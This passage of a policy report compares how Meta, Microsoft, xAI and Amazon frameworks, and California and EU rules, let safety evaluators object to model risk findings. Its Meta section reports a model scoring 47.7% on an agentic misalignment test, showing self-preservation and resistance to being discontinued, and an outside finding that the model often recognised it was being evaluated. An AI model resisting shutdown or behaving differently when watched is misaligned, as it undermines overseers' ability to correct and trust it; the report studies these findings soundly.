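The wording matters most if the two officials disagree. Suppose the evaluator convinces the Director that the model is high risk, but not the Chief AI Officer. If the two must assign the risk level together, the Director can refuse to agree to a lower one, and Meta does not say what would happen next. If either can approve deployment, the Chief AI Officer can do so at the later stage without the Director's agreement. So the framework has no procedure for recording or resolving a disagreement, even between the two people it puts in charge.

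Version 2 also changed what staff are likely to disagree about. In version 1.1, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the critical level if it could not mitigate the risk. According to the change log for version 2, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations." Meta also lowered the threshold for the upper levels. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario could not happen without it. Now it generally has to "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor.

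More models should therefore count as high risk, and a high rating alone no longer determines whether Meta can release them. Release now depends on whether the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A competent safety researcher could easily accept the rating and still object to the release.

Meta's framework leaves less room for argument about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Staff must provisionally rate a model high if it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, where a challenge counts as solved if one of ten attempts succeeds. They must then hold back deployment until they have run harder tests. An employee who saw a launch go ahead without those tests could report a clear breach. For biological weapons, the rating depends on whether performance is "sufficient" to contribute substantially to a scenario, so an evaluator would find it much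 harder to prove that anyone had broken the rule.

### The reporting protocol

Meta says it has a comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy. The section on reporting in version 2 of its framework adds that Meta "is developing further protocols" for reporting noncompliance with the framework or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk". That last phrase closely resembles the wording of California's frontier AI law.

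Meta's employees will be able to report concerns confidentially through internal channels, and anonymously if they choose. The protocol will include plans to regularly update the person who made the report on its status and any steps taken to resolve the issue. Microsoft does not promise such updates in its framework. Meta's updates could be very brief, though, and Meta does not commit to giving reasons if it decides to take no action.

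Meta says the protocol will explicitly protect employees from retaliation if they "in good faith report non-compliance or decline to engage in unlawful conduct." Meta does not mention employees who report a danger, although it invites them to do so in the protocol. The law or Meta's existing policy may protect them, and the omission could be accidental. An employee deciding whether to come forward would still want Meta to fix it, particularly because the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

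All reports will ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and what Meta calls its internal governance function. That function is a team that periodically reviews the company's risk management practices and oversees product teams' compliance. Meta does not describe it as approving models.

The first two recipients are the officials who make the determinations, which is a serious weakness in a channel for reporting noncompliance. An employee who believes that the Director skipped a required test would be sending the allegation to the Director. Anonymity may not help much, because only a few people work on each evaluation, and a report detailed enough to be useful could easily identify its author. The compliance team's copy is the main safeguard against the officials setting the report aside.

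When the evaluator disagrees with a decision, Meta's arrangement has an advantage because her objection reaches the people who can change the decision. At Microsoft, a report might never reach them. But she has probably already made her argument to the Director in the course of her work, and now needs someone with authority over the decision who has not yet made up their mind. The Chief AI Officer could be that person if the Director had decided alone. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but it is not among the listed recipients.

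The change log lists the reporting protocols among the additions in version 2, so they were apparently not in version 1.1. It is unclear whether Meta has finished them. The company described them mostly in the future tense in April, and the governance sections of its three model reports from April to July 2026 do not mention them. The July report still refers to version 2 of the framework.

### What the model reports record

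Meta has committed to publishing a preparedness report when it releases a new frontier model, explaining the rationale for deployment and describing the internal process that recommended it. When it introduced these reports, Meta said it would share "where our evaluations fell short". The reports would also be a good place to note any unresolved staff objection.

The first, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, came out on 28 April 2026. Meta's staff rated Muse Spark high risk without safeguards because they could not rule out that it would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. They judged that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer and the Director were the key decision-makers and coordinated with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. According to Meta, the review "resulted in alignment on deployment scope" and in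 sign-off on the risk ratings.

"Alignment" here seems to mean that the participants ended up in agreement, or at least willing to proceed. They could have agreed from the start or argued for weeks. The description refers only to departments, so it is unclear whether individual evaluators had a say in the final ratings. The report lists the preparedness and security teams as its authors, so the people who did the testing had some opportunity to include their doubts, but a team byline does not show whether every member accepted the conclusions.

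Meta did publish an awkward finding from outside the company. Apollo Research, an independent testing organization, found that Muse Spark recognized evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. Because Meta published both the concern and its response, readers can judge whether the response is adequate. Meta could treat objections from its own staff the same way, without naming anyone.

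Staff might reasonably have argued about at least one result, Muse Spark's score of 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, a test of how often a model takes harmful actions when working as an agent. In its framework, Meta gives a score of no more than 50% as an example of an acceptable result. Two of the three rival models in the comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored zero. Meta concluded that Muse Spark's tendencies, which included self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued, were within acceptable thresholds but warranted monitoring.

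An employee could have objected that a limit of 50% was far too generous, but she would have had no noncompliance to report, because the model had passed. Meta noted that the Meta AI app did not yet give the model the kind of autonomy that would make the behavior most dangerous, which is a decent answer to that objection. The next numbered version, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 1.1%, so Meta clearly thought the earlier result needed improvement.

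Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) followed in June and covers a version that reasons for longer and uses several AI agents at once. Meta did not rerun its tests of autonomous hacking, and assumed that the new version's abilities matched the original's. It reasoned that users would reach the model through a chat window without the necessary tools, and that it had already tested the original under riskier conditions. The argument is sensible, but an evaluator might want to contest the decision not to test. The governance section names the same two officials and mentions cross-functional review, but contains no sign of disagreement.

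By July, Meta was offering Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cyberattacks before safeguards. Yet the governance section of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is only one paragraph long. It names no decision-maker and omits the earlier account of who took part in the review. Meta may have seen no need to repeat a process it had already described. Still, readers learn less about whether the reviewers agreed on this release than they did about the first one.

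Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification along with information about its capabilities and relevant evaluations. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which describes a reasoning model offered to selected customers, does not give a classification under the framework, name anyone who approved the model, or mention a disagreement. It refers readers to a separate technical paper for the safety evaluations, and a rating could appear there. Several entries on the card, including the one for the acceptable use policy, contain only a note that the provider, Microsoft, has not supplied the information.

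### The biology dispute at each company

At Microsoft, the evaluator would rate the new model high and her colleagues would rate it medium. She could object in meetings and, if she doubted the tests themselves, in the written evaluation. If that failed, she could file a report. Microsoft invites reports of concerns about how it is implementing its framework, and a belief that staff have underrated a model is clearly such a concern. This invitation is the clearest sign from either company that an employee can object without alleging a violation.

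A Microsoft employee who reported a concern about a model's biological risks would then be relying on goodwill. Microsoft does not say whether someone who understands biology would read the report, or whether the executive officers would hear of it before deciding on the launch. It sets no deadline for a response, so an answer could come after the launch. If she reported anonymously, discussing the technical details with her might be difficult.

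At Meta, she would first have to choose between two kinds of report, and neither fits her situation well. She has no noncompliance to report, because staff ran the tests and the right officials assigned the risk level. She could report a specific and substantial danger only if she believed the release would create one, and she may just want other experts to check the results. Meta's general complaint policy might suit her better, but the framework does not set out the policy's terms.

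If an employee reported a danger after two officials had rejected her view, her report would go to the same two officials, with a copy to the compliance team. She would get updates on its progress, and might learn from them that the officials had reconsidered the evidence and stood by their decision. She could not then take the report any further under the protocol as Meta describes it.

Her best chance at Meta probably comes earlier, when the relevant research or product teams review the assessment of residual risk before deployment. A wider group of reviewers joins them "as needed". An evaluator who takes part in that review can make her case before the officials have committed themselves. Her case would be much weaker if they had already rated the model moderate or lower, since Meta considers such models safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

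Microsoft would reconsider the question after a material change in the model's risk profile. Meta updates a preparedness report when circumstances materially alter its earlier assessment, for example after a major incident or when it gives a model more capabilities or a wider release. An evaluator who was overruled the first time could prepare for that review if she still worked there and had kept a record of her reasons, which neither company says it would keep for her.

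She could not count on outsiders hearing about the dispute in the meantime. Microsoft publishes its classification of a model but does not commit to mentioning that an evaluator had proposed a higher one. Meta promises a fuller explanation of its decisions, but the Director of Alignment and Risk, one of the officials she disagreed with, is responsible for the preparedness reports where her objection might appear.

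## xAI and Amazon: what the frameworks say about staff concerns

In 2025 xAI promised employees a way to report, anonymously and without retaliation, that the company was not following its own framework. It left that promise out of the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. Meta is now developing a similar channel. Amazon's framework has no channel of this kind, but it requires evaluators to tell senior leaders when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Neither xAI nor Amazon states how an evaluator can contest a finding that a model is below a threshold.

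### Three versions of xAI's framework

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops the Grok chatbot and is now a subsidiary of his rocket company, SpaceX. Its promises to staff were already in place by 20 August 2025, when xAI (2025) updated what it then called its *Risk Management Framework*. The company wrote that "we will allow xAI employees to anonymously report concerns about nonadherence", with protection from retaliation. It noted that employees have whistleblower protections if they go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It also proposed surveying employees on where AI was heading, including future gains in capability and benchmark results.

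xAI drafted these provisions loosely. It put both the reporting promise and the survey in a list of information it "may publish", which is an odd place for a reporting channel. It did not say who would receive the reports or what that person would do with them.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and stated that it complied with California's frontier AI law. The company changed "We will allow" to "we allow", which suggests that the channel now existed. The whistleblower sentence and the survey did not change. xAI also began requiring its "risk owners", the people it makes responsible for particular risks, to periodically audit whether the company was following the framework and to watch for critical incidents.

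xAI (2026) dropped all three staff provisions from the June version and added two words about employees in a different place.

| Provision | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports of nonadherence, with protection from retaliation | "We will allow" | "We allow" | None |
| Statement that staff have whistleblower protections when approaching government agencies | Yes | Yes | None |
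| Survey of employees' views on AI progress | Proposed | Proposed | None |
| Employees as a source of warnings about incidents | None | None | "Employee escalation" |
| Checks that the company follows the framework | Regular review | Regular review and audits by risk owners | Legal and compliance reviews |
| Numerical conditions for release | Two | Two | None |

xAI does not explain the changes in the June document, which has no change log. The company had organized the December version around California's law. In June it adopted the terminology of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and did not mention California, so the staff provisions may simply have been lost in the rewrite. The channel itself may still exist.

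The June version does not mention SpaceX either, although SpaceX already owned xAI. An employee therefore cannot tell from it whether a dispute at xAI could go to SpaceX's executives or board. xAI says it expects to change the framework significantly as its models improve, and it may have revised the text again since June.

### What "employee escalation" covers

In December, xAI listed three ways risk owners might learn of a critical incident or an imminent threat: internal testing, automated monitoring and public comments on the social network X. In June, it added "employee escalation" and feedback from users and other outsiders.

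The list is about incidents, though. Once risk owners have identified one, xAI will investigate its causes and effects. It may cut off the accounts involved, temporarily shut down the system or hold a post-mortem. These are sensible responses to a model already causing trouble. An evaluator worried about next week's launch could perhaps call it an imminent threat, but the responses don't include reconsidering the decision to launch.

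Another passage might help the evaluator more. xAI says it may run smaller evaluations when it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has materially changed", and new test results from a staff member could give it that reason. But her complaint, as at Microsoft, is that her colleagues misjudged the model in the first place, and the model has not changed since.

The June version still mentions anonymous reporting. After releasing a model, xAI may gather information by "providing (anonymous) reporting channels", collecting user feedback and monitoring social media. The framework does not say that employees can use these channels, and it offers no protection from retaliation to anyone who does.

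It is also unclear who would hear an objection. In its short governance section, xAI says it has internal governance structures designed to meet its legal obligations and put the framework into practice. It names no committee or official, and throughout the June text the party that determines whether a risk is acceptable is just "xAI". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, includes xAI among five companies with fuller frameworks that sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

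### xAI's numerical limits

A breach would have been easier for an xAI employee to prove in 2025, because both versions of the framework from that year set two numerical conditions for deployment. The first condition was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry set, which xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The second was that the model have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

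If xAI had released a model that answered 80 of 1,000 restricted questions, anyone who had seen the score could have reported nonadherence, and the report would have been hard to dispute.

But an employee could easily have believed that a model was dangerous even though it had passed. The biology condition measured how often the model answered, which is a poor measure of how much its answers would help someone build a weapon. A model that answered 40 of 1,000 questions would have passed, even if those 40 were the ones that mattered most. The MASK limit also allowed a model to lie almost half the time. Anyone who objected to the limits themselves had no nonadherence to report. xAI had also said that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified.

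In June, xAI removed both numbers, along with the passage about benefits outweighing a benchmark's results. It now commits to proceed with a model only if it determines the risks are acceptable. To decide this, it reviews "risk tiers" that it does not set out, adds safety margins and considers how reliable the tests were. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

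This may well be a better way to decide, because expert testing can reveal dangers that a benchmark misses. But METR's December 2025 description of xAI as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks no longer fits. More of the decision now depends on judgment, so competent people have more to disagree about. The old reporting channel would not have helped much with such disagreements, because it covered only nonadherence, but it would have given an employee a first place to go.

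### Devin Kim's lawsuit

A former xAI manager says the company fired him for raising safety concerns while the August 2025 version of its framework was in force. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. On 9 June 2026, he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California. The case number is 26CV495445, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw.

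Kim's claims are still only allegations. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, summarizes the complaint. Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI's failure to prioritize safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would act unlawfully, with consequences ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He says Musk expected proper safety testing, but his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law.

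xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. A SpaceX representative faced questions about the dismissal at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026, which the company attended under subpoena after missing an earlier session. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's termination and of his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterwards that she believed the witness was lying, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported.

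Castillo Madrid's answer does little to settle what happened, because she neither denied Kim's account nor gave another reason for his dismissal. She works in government relations and might not have followed an employment dispute, but the lawsuit had been public for four months and she had come to answer questions about AI safety.

Kim testified at the same hearing. He said he had raised concerns that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. BKReader also reports his claim that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. Kim now has a public role in the debate as president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. That is a reason to wait for the evidence, though it doesn't make his account less likely to be true. Kang, writing two days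 after the hearing, mentions no ruling in the lawsuit.

The August framework probably would not have protected Kim, even if everything he alleges is true. xAI had said it "will allow" anonymous reports, so the channel may not have existed yet, and Kim was not acting anonymously. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he complained to his supervisors and was about to speak to the company's leaders in person. The framework protected people from retaliation for reporting nonadherence, but Kim's main complaint seems to have been that xAI cared too little about safety. He might be able to show that some of his warnings concerned breaches of the framework, but his claims rest on state law.

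Kim's case also differs from the evaluator's, since none of the news reports describes him contesting a formal finding about a particular Grok model. But he tried to escalate his concerns in a similar way. The planned presentation would have put them in front of people senior to the supervisor who had rejected them. If his account is right, that supervisor could prevent this by firing him. An objector at the NRC depends less on her manager, because a panel reviews her objection.

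Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, said AI companies could not answer basic questions on several subjects, including whistleblower protections, according to The Riverdale Press' *Unable to produce answers to basic questions* (2026). Her criticism covered companies that had testified at both hearings, not only SpaceX.

### Amazon's rule for reporting results

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year, but there is no sign of a later version. That October, Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which contains its answers to an international questionnaire, still referred to the framework as the basis for the company's testing.

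Amazon has three capability thresholds, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. A model reaches the weapons threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives a non-expert enough extra help, beyond other public tools, to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets this standard. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 2% to 10%, one evaluator might call this a fivefold increase in a terrible risk, while another might argue that a novice who still fails 90% of the time can't do it reliably.

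Evaluators first run what Amazon calls maximal capability evaluations to find the most a model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and tests whether they work. It will not deploy the model until the safeguards adequately reduce the risk.

The fourth section of the framework requires evaluators to inform senior leaders of "any evaluation that exceeds" a threshold by reporting it to the senior vice president in charge of the team developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review and approve the planned safeguards, and they consider the results of the safeguard tests when they make a "go/no-go decision" on the launch.

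This rule is good for handling bad news because the people who did the tests have to report the results, so a middle manager has no authority to withhold an alarming one. Amazon also identifies the recipients by position, which Google DeepMind does not do for its governance function. Two of the three recipients don't run the team that built the model, so they may find it easier to recommend a delay.

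However, evaluators have to escalate only results above the threshold, and the rule does not mention objections. If the team concludes that the model has not exceeded the threshold, it does not have to report to the three officials, however strongly a member disagrees. As at Google DeepMind, a mistaken finding that a model is below the threshold gets less attention than a finding that it is above. Amazon still reviews the results during its "launch processes", but it does not say who takes part or whether they would learn of the disagreement.

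The words "any evaluation" might give some help to an evaluator determined to raise a concern. Amazon says that one evaluation is usually not enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, so it combines automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to elicit dangerous behavior) and uplift studies (which compare people with and without access to the model). Read literally, the rule requires a report whenever any one of these exceeds the threshold, even if the rest do not and the team concludes that the model has not reached it. Senior leaders would then see a worrying uplift study along with the team's reasons for discounting it.

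That reading would be valuable, but it may not be what Amazon meant. The thresholds describe what a model can enable someone to do and don't include scores, so someone must first decide whether a study's result means the model exceeds the threshold, and that decision may be what is in dispute.

An evaluator who agrees that the model is dangerous but doubts the safeguards is in a better position, because senior leaders must review the report on the safeguard tests before they decide on the launch. If she helps write it, she can describe the attacks that succeeded and explain why they worry her. But Amazon does not require the report to include a minority view. Its framework gives "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors" as an example of adequate mitigation, and colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard if one attack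 in thirty succeeds.

### The evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon has published one detailed example of its framework in use. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the first comprehensive evaluation of that model's critical risks under the framework. At the time, Amazon considered Nova Premier its most capable multimodal model (one that can process images and video as well as text). It was also a "teacher" model, used for training other models.

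The paper's seven authors all worked for Amazon's responsible AI group. According to its transparency report, Amazon also had Nemesys Insights assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and METR assess automated AI research. This gave Amazon's evaluators in those two areas a second opinion. Colleagues would have found it much harder to dismiss a worried employee if an outside organization had agreed with her.

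Amazon says such assessments help its models "remain within defined safety thresholds before release". If Amazon found that Nova Premier had not exceeded a threshold, the duty to report to senior leaders would not have applied, even if some of the team disagreed. Employees could express dissent in one small way, by asking to have their names left off a published evaluation, but readers would have no way of noticing.

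Amazon commits to publishing information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, for example in the model's documentation, or "service card". It does not commit to disclosing disagreements among evaluators. Amazon could easily include one in a service card, for example by stating that some evaluators had judged the biology results to be closer to the threshold than Amazon concluded in its final assessment.

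### Norms for speaking up at Amazon

The phrases in Amazon's framework that sound most like an invitation to object are in an appendix on how the company protects its systems and data. The appendix covers subjects such as background checks, encryption and guards at data centers, and says that Amazon's security culture includes the principles "see something, say something", "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame". An employee who reported a suspicious login would be following these principles, even if the login turned out to be harmless.

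Amazon's security principle "when in doubt, escalate" would nearly solve the evaluator's problem if it applied to capability thresholds. She would need only a serious doubt about the finding to escalate, and "no blame" would protect her if the doubt proved unfounded. Amazon evidently knows how to run such a system, but its rule for the thresholds requires a report only when a result exceeds them, and Amazon does not extend the security principles to those decisions.

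Amazon's leadership principles also cover disagreement. The company begins its framework by saying that it looks to these principles every day to guide its decisions, and cites "Success and Scale Bring Broad Responsibility". Under another principle, "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit", which it does not cite there, Amazon expects leaders to respectfully challenge decisions they disagree with, even when doing so is uncomfortable, and to commit fully once a decision is final.

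The first half should help an evaluator. A junior researcher who tells a vice president that he has misread the biology results can say that she is doing what Amazon expects of her. Many companies have no such norm, and having one may make her more willing to speak up. But the norm puts no matching duty on the vice president, who can listen politely and go ahead without giving reasons.

The second half works well for most business decisions. A team that chooses the wrong website design can change it later, and endless argument might do more harm than the mistake. Releasing a dangerous model may be harder to undo. The evaluator's doubts also remain useful after the launch, because she knows which kinds of misuse to look for. The principle doesn't prevent her from raising new evidence, but she may worry that colleagues will see it as a failure to commit.

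The NRC also expects staff to commit to a decision after objecting to it, but it gives objectors a reasoned reply and keeps a record. The problem at Amazon is that an employee who disagrees and commits may have no reply, and no record of her objection beyond her own emails.

### If the evaluator worked at xAI or Amazon

Suppose the evaluator works at xAI in early 2026, under the December version. She believes that a new Grok model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the executive responsible disagrees. The model answers only 3% of the restricted questions, so it meets xAI's condition for release. She could report nonadherence anonymously, but xAI has followed the framework, so she has none to report. She could go to a government agency if she believed there was an imminent threat to public safety, but that would be hard to support with an ambiguous test result.

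xAI proposed surveying employees about capability gains and benchmark results, and listed the survey among the things it might publish. The survey was about general trends and was not designed to record objections to a release, but it might have given concerned employees a quieter way to be heard. If xAI had published it and many of the biology staff had said they expected the next model to be much better at laboratory work, outsiders could have asked what xAI was doing about it.

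Under the June version, the evaluator can point to "employee escalation" and take her concern to the risk owner for biological weapons. The risk owner may be the executive she disagrees with, since xAI doesn't say who fills these roles or whether they also approve releases. xAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments, but not to include or answer her objection. Her best argument is probably technical. xAI says its final decision takes account of how robust and reliable the tests were, so before that decision she can try to show that they missed something.

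At Amazon, much depends on whether an employee's team agrees with her. If it does, the team must report the result to the senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. An executive who disagrees cannot keep the dispute from them and would have to persuade them that the team was wrong. Of the five companies' rules, this one would most clearly get a positive finding past a skeptical manager.

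If her teammates side with the executive, she has to rely on persuasion. She could argue that her uplift study counts as an "evaluation that exceeds" the threshold and ask the team to report it. She could also contact the Chief Security Officer's staff herself, citing the principle of escalating when in doubt, though it was written for security problems. In its questionnaire answers, Amazon describes staff training and procedures for escalating reported incidents, but no channel for an employee who disputes a finding. The questionnaire had no question about this, so Amazon may still have such a procedure.

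If Amazon launches the model anyway, she has one more chance to raise her concern under the framework, because the company will test a deployed model again before any major update that could meaningfully improve its capabilities. She could then repeat the uplift study and compare the results. Amazon has not committed to reconsidering the question before such an update.

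## What laws and codes require companies to offer staff

An evaluator may have legal rights that are not in her employer's safety framework. California protects some AI employees who warn of catastrophic risks and makes large developers run an anonymous reporting process. Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk. None of these rules requires a company to keep an employee's objection with the risk determination, or to tell the public that she objected.

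The evaluator in the running example believes that a model has crossed the biological-weapons threshold, and the responsible executive does not. The rules would affect her as follows:

| Rules | Protection for her disagreement | Duty to record it | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | If she has reasonable cause to believe there is a serious danger or a violation | Only if she uses the anonymous process | Aggregated information about reports to the Attorney General |
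| EU code of practice | Encouraged, but the code is voluntary | None | Regulators get the test results, but not necessarily her objection |
| EU whistleblower rules | If she has reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach of the AI Act | Only as a report of a breach | Whatever she reports to the authorities |
| New York's AI law | None | None | Nothing about the dispute |
| Illinois | As in California, with broader protection under an older law | Only if she uses the anonymous process | Nothing about the dispute |

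### California's protection against retaliation

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties, including providing an anonymous reporting process, apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

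Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon earn far more than that, and so does xAI now that SpaceX's revenue counts too. Outsiders have a harder time telling how much computing went into a model. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in January 2026, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing limit. The list is probably longer now.

The law's strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator who tests whether models can help with biological weapons would almost certainly qualify, but a product engineer who happened to find the same problem might not. The Institute for Law & AI expects that courts may have to decide whom the term covers. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them for red-teaming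 and safety evaluations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

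A covered employee can take information about a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate it. So she doesn't need to file a formal report, and telling her manager that a model is too dangerous to release could be enough.

The evaluator can probably meet the 50-person minimum, since a biological weapon could easily hurt that many people. It is harder for her to show that the model makes such an attack a real danger. If she has weeks of test results and believes they show this, she has a respectable case. If she thinks only that the results are ambiguous and other experts should look at them, the law probably does not protect her, because she isn't claiming that the danger exists. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will find the standard so hard to assess that they keep quiet.

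An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong position in court. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also award her legal fees and order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's fines for retaliation are small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more to a large company. These protections were not yet in force in September 2025, when Devin Kim says xAI fired him.

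### When breaking a framework breaks the law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which was previously voluntary. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. An employee who reports that a large developer is not following its framework is therefore reporting a violation of the law. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report this to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, whether or not they work on risk.

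The law requires companies to cover ten topics in their frameworks, including how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company can cover both of these topics without explaining what happens when its evaluators disagree.

If a company did promise to record objections, an employee could report it for failing to do so. That would make the promise much more valuable to her, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out. While California was still working out its policy, Bullock and Arnold (2025) similarly warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that companies would hesitate to adopt strong policies if the law protected only reports of breaches of company policy. The legislature avoided that by protecting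 reports of danger as well, but the penalty for breaking one's own framework probably still gives companies some reason to avoid strong commitments.

Companies can also remove promises from their frameworks, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish a justification within 30 days. xAI dropped its staff provisions, and may have published a justification elsewhere or may have considered the change immaterial.

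When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to mention disagreement among its staff. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed its evaluators were unanimous could violate this ban. Omitting the disagreement would be much less risky, particularly because the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

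### California's anonymous process

Under SB 53, large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for making anonymous disclosures. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation. This is a lower standard than reasonable cause, so an evaluator who honestly believes her results indicate such a danger could use the process even if most of her colleagues found that far-fetched.

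An employee still needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that she could use the reporting process properly and have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished her. It also thinks companies will often be able to work out who sent a report.

The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. It does not have to explain why it rejected her view, so "we investigated and took no action" might be enough.

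The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The evaluator's report would then reach the board, which none of the five frameworks requires. If Meta is a large developer under the law, its directors must see the reports, even though its planned protocol leaves directors out.

The exception is that an officer or director has no right to see a report that accuses them of wrongdoing. The evaluator accuses nobody, so if the executive she disagrees with is an officer, he will probably get to read what she wrote.

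The process is also slow compared with a product launch. If an employee reports a concern two weeks before a release, the model could be public before she gets her first update or the directors see the report. The law does not require the company to delay the launch or show the report to the people approving it.

Outsiders would learn very little. Employee reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This yearly report won't cover disputes that stay inside the company. The evaluator would also take a risk if she went to the press, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure.

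### Challenging decisions under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to comply. Regulators will assume that a company following the code meets the corresponding requirements of the Act, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

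Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and can choose another way to do so.

In Commitment 8, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, companies agree to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", give enough resources to the people responsible, and promote a healthy risk culture. Google DeepMind's framework uses nearly the same phrase about levels of the organization.

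Under Measure 8.3, on healthy risk culture, companies will take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The code gives seven examples of signs that a company has such a culture, the second of which is "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk".

This describes the evaluator's situation better than anything in the American laws. She wants to challenge a decision about systemic risk, and she could do so without alleging a violation or an imminent catastrophe.

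Two of the other examples concern whether staff use their opportunities to speak up. In one, anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework. In the other, staff actively use the internal channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. A survey could reveal problems that can't be seen in a written policy, such as staff not trusting a hotline.

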